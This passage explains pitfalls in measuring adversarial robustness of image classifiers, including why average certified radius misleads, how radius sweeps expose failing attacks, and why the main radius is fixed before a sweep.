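Average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of these radii over a test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using it. They compare two classifiers, smoothed with σ = 1, on a dataset with two equally common classes. One always predicts the same class, so it is right half the time. The other has p_A = 0.9 for the correct class on every input, so it is always right after smoothing.

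| Noisy copies per input | ACR, same class every time | ACR, p_A = 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ACR ranking of the two classifiers changes twice as N grows, although the classifiers themselves stay the same. Above 200 copies, the useless classifier has the higher ACR. Its p_A is exactly 1, so its certified radius grows without limit as N increases, while the other classifier's radius can't exceed 1.28.

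ACR also rises when a classifier improves on inputs that are already easy. With σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0. This adds as much to the average as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 on a misclassified input, while raising it from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing.

To test whether this had affected research, Sun and colleagues designed a training method that favours easy images. It discards hard images partway through training, samples easy ones more often, and searches for noise that makes easy images fail. On CIFAR-10, the method achieved the highest ACR of any they compared. The table compares it with ordinary training on noisy images at σ = 0.5.

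| | Noisy images only | Easy images favoured |
|---|---|---|
| ACR | 0.562 | 0.760 |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0 | 68.7% | 59.3% |
| At 0.25 | 57.6% | 54.8% |
| At 0.5 | 45.7% | 49.6% |
| At 1 | 23.7% | 38.9% |
| At 1.75 | 4.8% | 23.0% |

The curves cross between 0.25 and 0.5. The method with the higher ACR is better at large radii but misclassifies more unperturbed images. Earlier methods with high ACRs had the same weakness. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress at large radii, but they dispute the claim that a higher ACR means better robustness overall.

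They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius across all values of σ. This suits a researcher looking for the best method at a fixed radius. But the resulting curve combines several classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the best result at radius 0 uses σ = 0.25, and the best at radius 2 uses σ = 1. A user deploying one classifier needs the curve for its σ. When N varies between studies, Sun and colleagues suggest publishing the distribution of p_A instead, estimated with a large N.

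### Using a sweep to test an attack

A sweep over radii can reveal that an attack is broken. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that the attack's success rate increases with the radius, and extending the plot until the success rate reaches 100%. They also expect accuracy to fall to that of random guessing when the changes to the input are very large.

For images on the 0–1 scale, an L-infinity attack with ε = 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network gives that grey image a single class, so only images of that class can be robust. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, robust accuracy therefore can't be above 10%. At ε = 1, an attack can turn any image into any other, so robust accuracy is zero unless the network predicts the same class for every image. A curve that stays at 30% at these radii shows that the attack is failing.

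In an extreme example from *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a VGG-16 network that reads paper ballots had an accuracy under attack of 0% at ε = 64/255 but 45.3% at ε = 255/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, so it is also 0% at 255/255, and the measured 45.3% is entirely due to the attack failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

A flat stretch in a curve can have a different cause. Another network in the same tests had 50% accuracy at 16/255 because the attack had changed the result for every image in one of two groups and for none in the other. Separate curves for the two groups would show this.

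If measured robust accuracy rises with the radius, researchers can correct the curve by keeping every counterexample they find and counting it at all larger radii. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change, like those in *Adversarial Frontiers*, produce a curve that can't rise, because they record one distance for each input. The original success rates are still worth publishing, since the correction hides evidence that the attack was unreliable.

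Passing these checks doesn't show that an attack is strong. On the small network, the success rate of the attack that changes only x2 rises with ε and eventually reaches 100%, yet the attack misses the counterexamples to (−1, 1.6) at radii from 0.3 up to 0.6. As a further check, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate changes. The 10-step attack in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* would probably fail this check, because the 100-step version was much stronger.

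### Fixing the radius before the sweep

A researcher who has seen two crossing curves can choose a radius that favours either network. An author who prefers A could report only ε = 0.05, and one who prefers B could report only ε = 0.03. The numbers in both papers would be correct, but a reader of just one would not know that the ranking reverses at the other radius.

The same problem arises by chance even when the true curves are identical. Suppose researchers test two equally robust networks on separate random samples of 100 images. More often than not, the two measured curves will differ by more than 10 points at some radius. If the researchers report that radius as their main result, the difference will look meaningful, and an ordinary significance test at that radius won't correct for their having searched for it.

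Researchers should therefore take the main radius from the application or an established convention, and write it down before they run the sweep. If they need results to choose it, they can choose it on one set of images and compute the final figures on another. The rest of the curve still shows whether the conclusion would change at a slightly different radius.

A sweep is easiest to interpret when the report includes:

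- the main radius, with its norm, unit and the reason for choosing it
- every radius checked, including 0 and any with unfavourable results
- the numbers of misclassified, proved, violated and unresolved inputs at each radius
- the number of inputs, how the researchers selected them, and the margin of error
- the verifier, attack settings and time limit, which should be the same for every network
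- the radii at which the curves cross, if they do
- for randomised smoothing, σ, N, α and the formula for the radius

With the four counts, a reader can calculate both edges of the band and any of the commonly used percentages. Publishing the largest proved radius and the smallest violated radius for each input is better, because a reader can then draw the band at radii not reported in the original study.
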